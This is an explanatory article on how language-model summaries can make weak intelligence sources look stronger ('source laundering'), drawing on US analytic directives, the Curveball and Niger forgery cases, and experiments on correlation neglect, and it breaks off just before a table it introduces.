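# Whether language model summaries launder weak sources in intelligence analysis

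## Sourcing in intelligence reports and what laundering means

Intelligence analysts turn collected information about foreign states, armed groups and other subjects into judgments that officials can use. Much of that information is second-hand, partial or deliberately misleading, so intelligence services try to record where each claim came from, how far the source deserves trust and how sure the analyst is. Large language models, programs that learn to write from vast amounts of text, can condense hundreds of reports into a page within seconds, and some agencies have begun to use them that way. These summaries might keep the claims but omit the record, making weak claims look well founded to the officials who read them.

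This effect can be called source laundering, by analogy with money laundering, which makes dirty money look clean. It predates language models; for example, the claims of an Iraqi informant code-named Curveball passed through several people before reaching the 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons. Judging what language models change requires knowing what the sourcing record should contain and where it can be lost.

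### From raw report to finished intelligence

A raw report is a single item as collected, such as an officer's account of a meeting with an informant, an intercepted call, a note from a partner service or a description of a satellite image. When the source is an informant, the officer who met them writes down what they said and how they claimed to know it. A colleague then edits the text for wider distribution, replacing whatever might identify the informant with a description such as "a businessman with indirect access". The report then goes to analysts. One who covers missile programmes may read dozens of such items in a day, weigh them against each other and write an assessment. Colleagues review the assessment before the agency sends it to policymakers as finished intelligence.

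The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. Its *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* defines a "disseminated analytic product" as an assessment, study, estimate or similar item that an agency's analysts create and the agency reviews and sends to outside readers. Those readers rarely see the raw reports, so they depend on the description that comes with each one, which ODNI calls a source descriptor. The descriptor should cover anything that affects quality, including the source's access to the information, motives, possible bias and expertise, whether anyone has validated the source, how old the information is, and whether an adversary may have planted it.

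Intelligence reports protect informants by describing them instead of naming them. Two agencies that hear from the same man may describe him in different words, and a reader who has only the descriptions cannot tell that they refer to the same person.

### The Admiralty scale

Many services shorten the description to a letter and a number. The letter rates the source's reliability, based on its record, and the number rates the credibility of the particular item of information. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024) reproduces the version in NATO doctrine, shown below.

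| Mark | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | No doubt about authenticity, trustworthiness or competence; a record of complete reliability |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubt; valid information most of the time |
| C | Fairly reliable | Some doubt; has given valid information before |
| D | Not usually reliable | Significant doubt; has given valid information before |
| E | Unreliable | Lacks authenticity, trustworthiness and competence; a record of invalid information |
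| F | Cannot be judged | No basis for rating the source |
| 1 | Confirmed | Other independent sources confirm it; fits other information |
| 2 | Probably true | No confirmation; fits other information |
| 3 | Possibly true | No confirmation; agrees with some other information |
| 4 | Doubtfully true | No confirmation; possible, but no other information exists |
| 5 | Improbable | No confirmation; other information contradicts it |
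| 6 | Cannot be judged | No basis for rating the item |

F and 6 mean that there isn't enough information to judge, though they are easy to misread as the lowest ratings. A new informant gets an F because nobody yet knows whether to believe him, while one who has already given bad information gets an E. The condition for the top credibility mark matters a great deal for summaries. An item gets a 1 only if other, independent sources confirm it, so ten copies of one report cannot raise it from a 3 to a 1.

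NATO doctrine tells officers to judge the two marks separately, so a trusted source can report something improbable (A5) and an unknown source can report something that fits all the other information (F2). Icard reviews experiments in which officers fail to do so.

The scale also doesn't record lineage, the chain of earlier reports that a report copies or relies on. A reader who sees "F3" can't tell whether another report rests on the same person. Kantor, Egan and colleagues (2017) addressed this gap in the exchange of warnings about computer attacks in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment*. They interviewed experts ranging from system administrators to policymakers, and recommended that every report state whether it is the first report of an incident or derives from one already in circulation. The writer can easily supply this information, but a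 reader would find it much harder to reconstruct later.

### Likelihood and confidence

A finished assessment adds the analyst's own uncertainty, expressed as likelihood (how probable an event is) and confidence (how solid the grounds for the judgment are). An analyst with excellent polling may have high confidence that an election is a toss-up. An analyst who thinks a coup is likely on the word of one untested source should report low confidence.

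Ordinary words express likelihood imprecisely. In tests that Icard reviews, officers took "possible" to mean anything from 4% to 80%, and "probable" anything from 10% to 99%. To address this, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually cited as ICD 203 (Intelligence Community Directive 203), requires analysts who express a likelihood to use terms from one of two matching sets, which intelligence people call words of estimative probability.

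| Range | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The table does not include "may" or "could." It also omits "is," because the scale stops at 99% and an analyst who writes that something *is* happening is stating a fact rather than a likelihood.

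ODNI's directive lists the bases for confidence, chiefly the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the source material, and the analyst's grasp of the topic, but it attaches no numbers or thresholds to phrases like "high confidence". It also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

Confidence levels are also hard to combine. Kantor and colleagues imagine an organisation that receives two warnings of the same threat, each marked "medium", and ask whether together they amount to "high". If both reporters first thought the threat was serious and then lowered their estimates, the pair should be reassuring. If both first saw no danger and then grew worried, the pair is more alarming than either warning alone. The researchers found no clear answer. Any person or machine that condenses several reports has to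 combine confidence levels in this way, usually with less information than the original reporters had.

### What the US directives require

The current ICD 203, signed in January 2015 by James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, sets five standards for analysis. Analysis must be objective, independent of politics, timely, based on all available sources, and in line with nine rules of "tradecraft". Several of these rules bear directly on summaries. Analysts should identify their sources and describe the quality of those sources. They should explain what makes a judgment uncertain, including gaps in the information. They should separate the content of the underlying reports from their own assumptions and conclusions, and assess plausible rival explanations. Under the rule on accuracy, the reader should receive the message the analyst meant to send.

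Almost all of these tradecraft rules use "should", even the requirement to name sources. ODNI reserves "must" for the likelihood vocabulary and the ban on mixing it with confidence levels.

Its companion, ICD 206, which the Federation of American Scientists dates to 22 January 2015, is stricter about the mechanics of citation. Analysts must add a numbered endnote whenever they cite a source in the text or a judgment depends on one. Each endnote needs an identifier precise enough to retrieve the document, and should point to the "most original source" that gives the information in usable form. For example, an analyst who has a newspaper's version of a diplomatic cable should cite the cable itself if they can get it. Analysts must take descriptions of intelligence sources from the source documents, and must flag and explain any substantial change.

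ODNI also wants a source summary statement, a short passage on the evidence as a whole, though this is "strongly encouraged" and not required. It should describe the strengths and weaknesses of the sources, which of them matter most, and which are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting". Of everything in the two directives, this statement comes closest to preventing analysts from counting one source several times.

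In a crisis, an agency may also send out a product without its sourcing and reissue the full version up to 30 days later. Versions for the public omit sourcing entirely. The most important limit for language models is that ICD 206 covers only products that an agency sends to outside readers. It does not cover a summary that an analyst generates for her own use in the morning, but it does cover the assessment she writes from that summary in the afternoon. She can then meet the rules only by going back to the raw reports.

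Section 603 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would put the ICD 203 standards into statute and change most instances of "should" to "shall". It would also require agencies to include a section on tradecraft in each all-source product, covering sources and uncertainty among other things. Products under 300 words and those for the President's Daily Brief would not need that section, though they would still have to meet the standards. Its absence would matter in a short summary. The text was still a bill when the committee recommended it in August 2026. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), another section would order a review of how agencies label intelligence that AI has generated or modified. MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open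 Source Data AI Services Guidelines* reports that a December 2024 standard already sets out how officers should cite AI-generated reports and services.

### How a language model writes a summary

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation of everything before it. To get a summary, a user gives the model the documents and an instruction to condense them. The model normally writes new sentences instead of copying them from the documents. An F3 rating at the head of a report therefore appears in the summary only if the model reproduces it or writes an equivalent.

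An agency's archive is far larger than the amount of text a model can take in at once. The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software first splits every document in the archive into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user asks a question, the software converts it the same way and finds the passages with the closest numbers. It adds those passages to the model's input with the question, and the model writes an answer from them, often with a reference after each sentence.

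The search step selects passages that resemble the question. Unless it is built to use source ratings, it ignores whether a passage comes from an A source or an E, and the software may have split the claim from the header that contains the rating. A better-designed summarising program could in principle read source citations stored as data and keep them with the claims. ODNI publishes a technical specification for capturing citations this way, partly to make intelligence reporting easier to trace.

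People inside the US military are also asking whether such systems can meet ICD 203. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an undated research question from an Air Force intelligence staff, calls RAG summaries too useful to ignore but warns that identical inputs can give different outputs, that it is hard to see how a model arrived at its text, and that the model may invent its sources. It reports no test results and is useful mainly as a sign of what worries practitioners. The worry it states most sharply, invented sources, is a different fault from laundering.

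### Laundering, fabrication and error

Laundering means presenting a claim so that it seems better supported than its sources justify, whether or not anyone intends it. One way to test for it is to compare two equally careful readers, one who sees the raw reports with all their ratings and caveats and one who sees only the summary. If the second reader is more confident in the claim, the summary has laundered its sources. A summary that leaves the second reader less confident than the reports warrant is also a bad summary, but its fault is excess caution.

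A fabricated claim has no source. It can do great damage, but a reader can catch it by looking up the reference and finding nothing there. A laundered claim passes that check because the document exists and mentions the subject, but the summary describes the matter differently from the document.

Laundering differs from plain error, which is a false claim, because a laundered claim may be true. If inspectors later confirm the suspicion, the official who read the summary still had no good reason to be so sure when she read it. Conversely, "An untested source reports, second-hand, that the plant may make rocket fuel" is faithful to its source even if the plant turns out to make paint. Measuring laundering therefore requires comparing summaries with their sources rather than with the facts.

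### An invented dossier

In this invented example, an analyst has four reports and wants to know whether a factory makes rocket fuel.

| Report | Kind | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human source, rated F3 | His cousin says the plant "may" make rocket fuel |
| 2 | Report from a partner service | The same source as in Report 1, whom the partner does not name |
| 3 | Newspaper article | Officials who had read Report 2 |
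| 4 | Satellite image | New tanks, "consistent with several uses" |

A language model condenses the four reports into one line: "Multiple sources confirm the plant is producing rocket fuel." Nothing in the line is fabricated in the sense above, since three of the four reports concern rocket fuel at this plant. The line may even be true, but it has three faults.

The first is lost origin. The claim began with a cousin and reached the service through an informant whose record nobody can judge, but the summary mentions neither of them. The official therefore cannot ask how the cousin would know. If the informant later proves to be a fraud, the agency cannot easily find the judgments that relied on him.

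The second is false corroboration. Corroboration is support from a source that learned of the matter independently, but Reports 1, 2 and 3 all go back to one conversation between relatives. Report 4 is independent, but it supports rocket fuel no more than the other uses of a tank. The word "confirm" amounts to a credibility mark of 1, which these reports cannot justify. An honest analyst could also make this mistake. Because the partner service withholds the name, an analyst could spot the link between Reports 1 and 2 only from matching details. ICD 206 also lets analysts write their own descriptions of public sources, so someone unaware of what the officials had read might well describe the newspaper as a separate source.

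The third fault is that the summary drops caveats. It changes the cousin's "may" to "is" and omits the F3 rating and the warning that the tanks fit several uses.

A made-up example shows how much false corroboration alone can raise an analyst's estimate. Suppose the analyst starts with a 20% chance that the plant makes rocket fuel, and that a report like the first is twice as likely to appear if the plant makes it as if it doesn't. In odds, 20% is 1 to 4. One report doubles that to 1 to 2, or 33%. If the analyst mistakes Reports 1 to 3 for three independent reports, the odds double three times, to 2 to 1, or 67%. In ODNI's vocabulary, the mistake changes the judgment from "unlikely" to "likely", though 67% is still too low to justify "confirm". The tanks should not change either figure if rival uses explain them equally well.

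The faults can occur one at a time. "Multiple sources report that the plant may be producing rocket fuel" keeps the caveat but falsely implies corroboration. "A human source reports that the plant is producing rocket fuel" gives the right number of sources but omits the doubt. A faithful version must address all three faults: "One source of unknown reliability, citing a relative, reports that the plant may make rocket fuel. A partner report and a press article repeat him and add no support. Imagery shows new tanks that fit several uses." This takes about forty words where the model used nine, and a request for a shorter summary encourages the model to cut those extra words.

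## How weak sources passed as strong ones in the Iraq weapons estimate

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons. They judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and they described mobile factories for making them. After the invasion of March 2003 the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its biological stocks more than ten years earlier, and found no evidence of the factories.

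Two official inquiries then compared the estimate with the raw reports behind it, which outsiders can seldom do. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published *U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* in 2004, with many passages blacked out. President George W. Bush's Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction, usually called the Silberman-Robb Commission after its chairmen, published its *Report to the President of the United States* in 2005.

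### One man's story

The Iraqi whom intelligence officers codenamed Curveball arrived in Munich from North Africa in November 1999 and asked for asylum. CBS News later identified him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan (Prados 2007, *The Record on Curveball*). He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that Iraq had several mobile units for producing biological agents and that one had started work as early as 1997. He also said he was present when an accident at one unit killed 12 people.

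His statements were translated twice before any American analyst read them. He spoke in English and Arabic, which interpreters translated into German. The Defense HUMINT Service, the branch of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that handles human sources, then translated the German into English. It sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The BND would not let Americans question him, saying he refused to speak to them, and it withheld the original transcripts.

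Nobody on the American side took responsibility for finding out who Curveball was. Defense HUMINT officials told the Silberman-Robb Commission that their service was only a "conduit" and that analysts validated a source by finding his information credible. The analysts judged his story detailed, consistent and technically possible, but they could not check whether he had worked where he claimed. They therefore had some basis for rating the credibility of his information on the Admiralty scale, but almost none for rating his reliability as a source.

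One American official did meet Curveball before the war. In May 2000 a Defense Department specialist on loan to the CIA examined him for signs of exposure to biological agents, or vaccination against them, to test his story of the accident. The result was inconclusive. The specialist noticed that Curveball seemed to have a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the BND had said he spoke none. The specialist later told Senate staff that the officer in charge of debriefing Curveball "had fallen in love with his asset".

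Early in 2001 the BND also reported that Curveball was "out of control" and that it could not find him. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. The CIA's weapons analysts knew of these problems but kept their confidence in him. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the CIA had withheld important information about his reliability from many analysts elsewhere who needed it.

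Satellite images from 2001 contradicted his story by showing a wall across the path that his trailers supposedly used. Analysts could not reconcile the images with the rest of his account, so they set them aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool American satellites.

### From "suggests" to "has"

The claim hardened over the next two years as officials repeated it. The Commission quotes the successive versions.

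| Date | Where the claim appeared | How officials put it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | Special Intelligence Report | "credible reporting from a single source suggests" production; "cannot confirm" it |
| October 2001 | Report from the CIA's weapons analysts | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| September 2002 | CIA Director George Tenet, speaking to Senate committees | "we know" that Iraq can produce agents in mobile units |
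| October 2002 | National Intelligence Estimate | Iraq "has" biological weapons (high confidence) |

The first version gives the number of sources and notes the lack of confirmation, so a careful reader could tell roughly how much to trust it. Curveball was the main source for all four versions. Between the first and the last, the agencies gained a few more items, none of them strong evidence.

In the estimate, the drafters attributed the claim about mobile factories to "multiple sources", but Curveball had supplied about 100 detailed reports and each of the others only one. They described him as a defector whom the agencies "deemed credible". According to the Commission, they apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but a lay reader would think they meant that he was trustworthy. They did not mention that American agencies had never gained direct access to him, or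 that the BND had trouble handling him.

Senator Richard Durbin asked for the estimate on 9 September and wanted it within three weeks, though the agencies normally take several months. They held one long meeting to agree the text. The Commission nevertheless thought the deadline had made little difference to the judgments.

Curveball's reports also influenced judgments on subjects he had not reported on. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the Commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq had little of a chemical programme. The biological reports then "pushed" them the other way, because they reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. The Commission uses the term "layering" for building one judgment on another without carrying over the doubts about the first. Policymakers read judgments on biological and chemical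 weapons that seemed to reinforce each other, and they had no way of knowing that one informant had helped to shape both.

The chemical judgment had a further weakness, which shows that false corroboration does not require a human source. It rested mainly on satellite pictures of trucks at ammunition depots. During 2001 and 2002 the agencies more than doubled their imagery of suspected Iraqi weapons sites, but the analysts did not realise how much coverage had grown. They saw more pictures of trucks and inferred that truck activity had increased. Much of the apparent increase may have come from the extra photography.

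### What the other sources were worth

Three other people had each given a single report that seemed to support Curveball.

Another Iraqi asylum seeker said in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable facilities for producing biological weapons, but he contradicted this in October 2003. CIA analysts asked Defense HUMINT to find out why. Defense HUMINT gave the Commission no further information, and nobody recalled or corrected the original report.

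The second was a defector whom the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein, had brought to the DIA in February 2002. He said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories to evade UN inspectors. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence points out that his report concerned research laboratories and did not discuss mobile production, so even if true it supported a weaker claim than the one in the estimate. The officer who debriefed him suspected that someone had coached him and thought he had embellished much of his information. The report that the DIA distributed omitted these doubts, described him as a "first time reporter who is considered reliable" and added that he had passed a polygraph test.

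By May 2002 the DIA had decided that he was unreliable, and it issued a fabrication notice, a formal warning that a source has invented information. But it did not recall the report or attach the notice to it electronically. An analyst who found the report had to remember the notice and realise that it applied to this source, who was not always easy to identify from the report. His claim began to appear in finished intelligence again in July 2002, and the drafters of the estimate used it in October.

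The last source reported that Iraq had fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. The foreign intelligence service that passed on this report refused to identify the source for fear of leaks, so the Americans could not assess the person's access or rule out a connection with Curveball. The Commission's discussion of this source remains classified.

Analysts also counted several pieces of physical evidence as support for Curveball's account. UN inspectors had obtained Iraqi notes from the mid-1990s that mentioned mobile fermentation, which showed that Iraqis had considered the idea. American contractors had found Curveball's design workable. Satellite images showed buildings where he said the factories were, but analysts who looked for the mobile factories found none.

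All of this evidence confirmed details surrounding the claim, but not the claim itself. A CIA officer who distrusted Curveball argued in December 2002 that the matching locations proved only that he had been there, and that he could have learned some of the rest from public material. A summary that uses the word "corroborated" therefore needs to state what was corroborated, which for the images was the existence of the buildings.

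### The doubts that did not reach Powell

In late September or early October 2002, as the agencies were finishing the estimate, Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations, had lunch with a BND representative and asked for access to Curveball. By Drumheller's account, the German told him that Curveball was "crazy", had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and warned that the BND would deny all this in public. According to Prados's summary of Tenet's memoir, the representative denied years later that he had used the word fabricator, and said he had warned only that Curveball was a single source whose information nobody could verify. Drumheller passed the warning on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence.

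The two sides met on 19 December in the office of John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, who did not attend. One of Drumheller's senior officers argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball and that the agency should not rely on him. The CIA's leading analyst of Iraqi biological weapons insisted just as strongly that he was reliable. McLaughlin's executive assistant, who regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case, wrote a memorandum on the result. He began by stating that the agencies had judged Curveball credible after "an exhaustive review", then gave five reasons for believing him. He mentioned that the BND might be downgrading its opinion only further down, among questions and answers.

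This was a handoff, a step at which the next person may see only what the previous person wrote. Someone who read the memorandum but missed the meeting would have learned that Curveball was sound and that some questions remained, although the person who argued against him had said that the CIA should not use his information. The Commission found the same pattern along the whole chain, with criticism of Curveball that "grew less pointed" when officers put it in writing and as it rose through the ranks.

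Secretary of State Colin Powell spent days at CIA headquarters trying to remove every doubtful item from his United Nations speech. On 27 January 2003, the CIA's station in Germany cautioned headquarters that the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, had been unable to verify Curveball's reports. On 4 February, the day before the speech, the specialist who had met Curveball read the draft and e-mailed his doubts. A CIA official replied that "in the interest of truth" they owed somebody "a sentence or two of warning". The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability* reports no evidence that anyone gave that warning.

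Powell told the Security Council that an "eye-witness account" of the mobile factories "has been corroborated by other sources". One of his sources was the man whom the DIA had declared a fabricator nine months earlier. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the fabrication notice attended two of the meetings that reviewed the speech. He did not object, because he did not realise the passage under discussion came from that source.

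Drumheller says he told McLaughlin shortly before the speech that Curveball might be a fabricator, and that McLaughlin replied, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." McLaughlin disputed this account in a statement of 1 April 2005, which Prados reproduces. He wrote that he had no memory of such a meeting, that his calendar showed none, and that he would never have let Powell use the material if anyone had made the doubts clear to him. He argued that if the BND had given a warning in the autumn of 2002, someone should have immediately issued a formal written notice and withdrawn some or all of the reports. Tenet also denied that anyone had told him of a problem before the war.

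The argument about a formal notice is good because a doubt that officers only mention in conversation does not reach everyone who reads the report. On the disputed memories, the Commission was confident that officers had expressed doubts to McLaughlin in some form but could not establish how fully. It found no evidence that CIA leaders had passed these doubts to Powell. Prados finds the denials hard to reconcile with the other evidence.

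McLaughlin also explained why he had trusted the reports at the time. Curveball had produced close to a hundred, many highly technical, an independent laboratory had found his designs workable, and four intelligence services had met and judged the reporting credible. But all the reports came from one man. The laboratory had shown only that someone could build such a machine, and the four services had all judged Curveball's account.

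After the invasion, troops found two trailers that looked like the factories Curveball had described, which briefly seemed to support his account. When officials showed him photographs of the trailers, he picked out familiar components. The CIA cited the trailers that May as evidence of a hidden weapons programme, but the Iraq Survey Group later concluded that they almost certainly made hydrogen. Investigators in Iraq then learned that Curveball's employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year his secret project supposedly began. Travel records showed that he was abroad at the time of the fatal accident. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004 and recalled his reports two months later.

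### The President's Daily Brief

Senior officials had been reading about Iraqi weapons long before the estimate, in the President's Daily Brief and a companion publication with a wider circulation. The Commission, which saw only a limited selection of articles from the Brief, thought these daily products were more misleading than the estimate. The writers drew on much the same intelligence, but they used alarming headlines, sometimes stronger than the articles beneath them, and often didn't say how uncertain a judgment was. They attributed claims to multiple sources when nearly everything came from one, and they used information from the known fabricator months after the DIA's notice.

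The Commission also found that a "drumbeat" of articles made it seem that many reports backed one another up, "where in fact there were very few sources". The CIA sometimes told policymakers about a report that suggested a weapons programme and then failed to tell them about later information that cast doubt on it.

When an official who read the series asked a follow-up question, the CIA often published its answer as another article in the series. One official's strong interest in a subject could therefore produce many articles, and other officials might take the number as a measure of the subject's importance.

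The Brief resembles an automated summary more than any other product in this case does. Each morning, its writers condensed a large archive into short items for people who would not read the originals. The series could mislead even if every item was accurate. If ten items in a year correctly state that a defector has described mobile factories, a reader who does not know it is the same defector each time may think there were ten. Software that writes a new summary for each question could create the same impression much faster.

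The Commission found that analysts usually could not tell from the text of a series of CIA reports whether one person had spoken several times or several people had spoken once each. Even a careful writer could therefore not always have avoided presenting one source as several.

### What the public version left out

On 4 October 2002, three days after the agencies published the classified estimate, the CIA released an unclassified white paper on the same subject. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence compared the main judgments of the two documents.

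| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | "We judge that Iraq has" some agents | "Iraq has" some agents, which it could use "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |
| Chemical production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four named agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production", "probably including" the four |
| Chemical stockpile | "we have little specific information"; probably at least 100 tons, possibly 500 | "probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" |
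| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies think them meant for enriching uranium; the Department of Energy disagrees | "Most intelligence specialists" think so; "some believe" they are for conventional weapons |
| Drones | Probably for spreading biological agents; Air Force intelligence disagrees | Most analysts believe they are probably for spreading biological agents |

The editors kept some hedges and added one. But their "probably" in the second row applies to which chemicals Iraq was making, while the original "we assess" applied to whether it was making any.

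The phrase "most intelligence specialists" hid an even split, among four agencies that analysed evidence of every kind, over whether the tubes were for enriching uranium. The majority in the estimate came from two more agencies, whose main job was to collect intercepts and imagery. The editors also removed the Department of Energy's name, which hid that the government's own nuclear experts were among the doubters. After the war, CIA analysts came to agree that the tubes were most likely for rockets.

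The official in charge of the white paper told the committee that he regarded deleting "we judge" and "we assess" as a matter of style. He did not know which body would appear as the author, so he had told the drafter to avoid "we". He thought the heading "key judgments" made it clear that everything beneath was an assessment. But a similar paper in 1998 almost entirely avoided "we" and still expressed doubt, with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests" and "Iraq probably". Officials removed the named dissents for security reasons. If Iraq learned that an American agency believed the tubes were for rockets, it could use that explanation as a cover story.

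Politics may have played a part too. The CIA started the white paper in May 2002, months before anyone requested the estimate it was supposed to summarise. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, argues that this order suggests a publicity campaign came first and the intelligence conformed to it. The Commission found no case in which political pressure had changed an analyst's judgment, though it acknowledged that the atmosphere did not encourage scepticism.

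The classified text also lacked caution. Its key judgments stated without qualification that Baghdad "has chemical and biological weapons". The estimate said twice that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme before acknowledging, on page 13, that analysts knew less about the programme than they had before the 1991 Gulf War. It was 90 pages long, and the Commission thought that its length encouraged busy readers to stop at the key judgments, which had fewer caveats.

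### The uranium from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports on a supposed deal for Iraq to buy uranium from Niger. One included the "verbatim text" of an agreement for 500 tons. In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents about the same agreement. An official who had read the reports might have taken the documents as confirmation.

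The documents describing a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger were crude forgeries. One dated a meeting "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The International Atomic Energy Agency immediately recognized them as fakes when it received copies in early 2003. The CIA then concluded that the three original reports of the deal also derived from the forged documents, and it recalled the reports in April. This was circular reporting, in which a claim from one source arrives by several routes and people mistake it for claims from several sources.

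The Senate committee's *Niger Conclusions* found that suspicion of Iraq was defensible before the documents arrived. After that, the CIA could have tested the claim but did not do so for months. The State Department's analysts warned in October that the documents looked doubtful. In January, when the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for evidence on Iraq's nuclear programme apart from the tubes, the CIA cited "fragmentary reporting" about African uranium and did not mention the warning. That month, President Bush told Congress that the British government had learned of Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa.

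It is hard to say how much of the reporting was circular. A foreign service claimed to have further support for the Niger deal but would not name its source, so the Americans could not judge whether that support was independent. The Commission thought that extensive sharing of intelligence without details of its sources helped explain why Western services seemed so unanimous about Iraq.

### Which failures a faithful summary would have prevented

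The table sorts these failures by the three faults of the invented dossier and shows whether a writer who accurately condensed the available reports would have avoided each one.

| What went wrong | Fault | Would a faithful summary have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| The drafters credited the mobile factories to "multiple sources" | False corroboration | Yes, by stating how many reports came from each person |
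| They called Curveball "credible" when they meant plausible | Lost caveat | Yes |
| Editors cut "we judge" and the named dissents from the white paper | Lost caveats | Yes, except where secrecy required the cut |
| Daily articles repeated one man's claims | False corroboration | Only if each article identified the claim as an old one |
| Analysts reused the fabricator's report | Lost origin | Only if the notice was attached to the report |
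| The Niger reports and documents seemed to support each other | Lost origin and false corroboration | No, until someone examined the documents |
| CIA officers' doubts did not reach Powell | Lost caveats | Only if the officers had put them on file |

Two of the most serious failures are not in the table because they happened before anyone summarised anything. One was that Defense HUMINT did not try to establish whether Curveball was who he claimed to be. Its 100 reports were fabrications, so even the most careful summary would have passed on false information.

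The other was prior belief. Analysts remembered underestimating Iraq before 1991, and they expected it to hide things. When satellites found no factory at the site near Baghdad that the other asylum seeker had described, they assumed that Iraq was hiding it. The drafters likewise assumed that Iraq had moved Curveball's factories since he defected. The CIA analysts who defended him already knew about the drinking, the disappearances and the wall, so they would have learned nothing new from a fuller summary. It might have helped readers such as Powell and Drumheller, who wanted to know how strong the evidence was and assumed that there was more of it.

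An honest account of the sources would probably not have led the agencies to the right conclusion. The Commission accepted that they had good reasons for suspicion, because Iraq had used chemical weapons, had lied to inspectors and could not account for its old stocks. It concluded that an estimate that relied openly on that history "would still have been wrong, but it would have been far more defensible".

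## How analysts without a model judge sources, and whether structured techniques help

The analysts who trusted Curveball had no language model, and they still treated one man's hundred reports as a solid body of evidence. It therefore makes sense to compare a model's summaries with the work of real readers rather than an ideal analyst. Economists and psychologists have measured how people respond when several reports share one origin. Defence researchers have tested how analysts use source ratings and whether structured techniques improve their judgment.

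### Counting one signal four times

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid volunteers in Bonn, mostly students, to estimate how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers, A to D, each produced an estimate that was noisy but right on average. One group of volunteers saw all four estimates. Another group saw A's estimate and three messages, each averaging A's estimate with that of B, C or D. Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows A's number can work out B's from the average of the two. The volunteers knew how the messages were calculated, and before starting they had to pass a quiz that included calculating some of them.

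In one task, computers A to D produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The group with overlapping messages saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, because the last three numbers had each been averaged with A's 12. Taking these at face value and averaging them gives 9.88, which is too high because A's number is counted in all four. Doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12 recovers B's original 9, and the same method works for C and D. The median answer was 8 among people who saw the original numbers and 9.1 among those who saw the overlapping ones. The two groups differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks, with the second group's answers shifted towards A's number.

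Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann gave each answer a score, χ, defined by

estimate = average of the four original numbers + 3/8 × χ × (A's number − average of the other three).

A person who removes the overlap completely scores 0, and one who treats the four messages as independent scores 1. In Enke and Zimmermann's appendix, the median score was 0.68 for the 47 people who saw overlapping messages and 0.05 for the 47 who saw the originals. Tripling the pay made people work longer but left the medians almost unchanged, at 0.65 and 0.02. Most people either removed nearly all of the overlap or ignored it, which the medians don't show.

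The mistake almost disappeared with only two computers and two messages. It came back with two computers and four messages, though the arithmetic was no harder. Alternating between overlapping and independent messages, which drew attention to the difference, reduced the mistake substantially. So did a hint to think carefully about what the messages contained, because most people could do the arithmetic but had not noticed that they needed to.

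An analyst with two reports may well see that one repeats the other, but an analyst with sixty probably won't, and agencies want language models for sets of that size. A summary may not need to do any calculation for its readers, though, because a plain statement that three reports repeat one man's account might be enough to make many of them discount the copies.

Analysts also face a harder task than the volunteers, who knew about the overlap from the start. Participants in *Motivated Mislearning* (Bolte and Fan, 2022) had to infer it. They received signals about their own score on an intelligence test and judged whether the signals came from the same source. They underestimated how strongly identical signals point to a common source, and the error was larger when the news was flattering. Analysts might be similarly slow to question a second report that supports their view, although vanity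 about a test score is a different motive from professional conviction.

### Four articles and one expert

News reports are closer to an analyst's daily reading than numbers from computers. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports five online experiments, each with 240 Americans. In the basic version, one group read four invented articles predicting that Japan's economy would improve and one predicting the opposite, and each article cited a different expert. A second group read the same articles, but all four optimistic ones cited the same expert. A third group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated their agreement with the optimistic view from 0 to 100.

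The table shows how much more confident people were than those who had read one article on each side.

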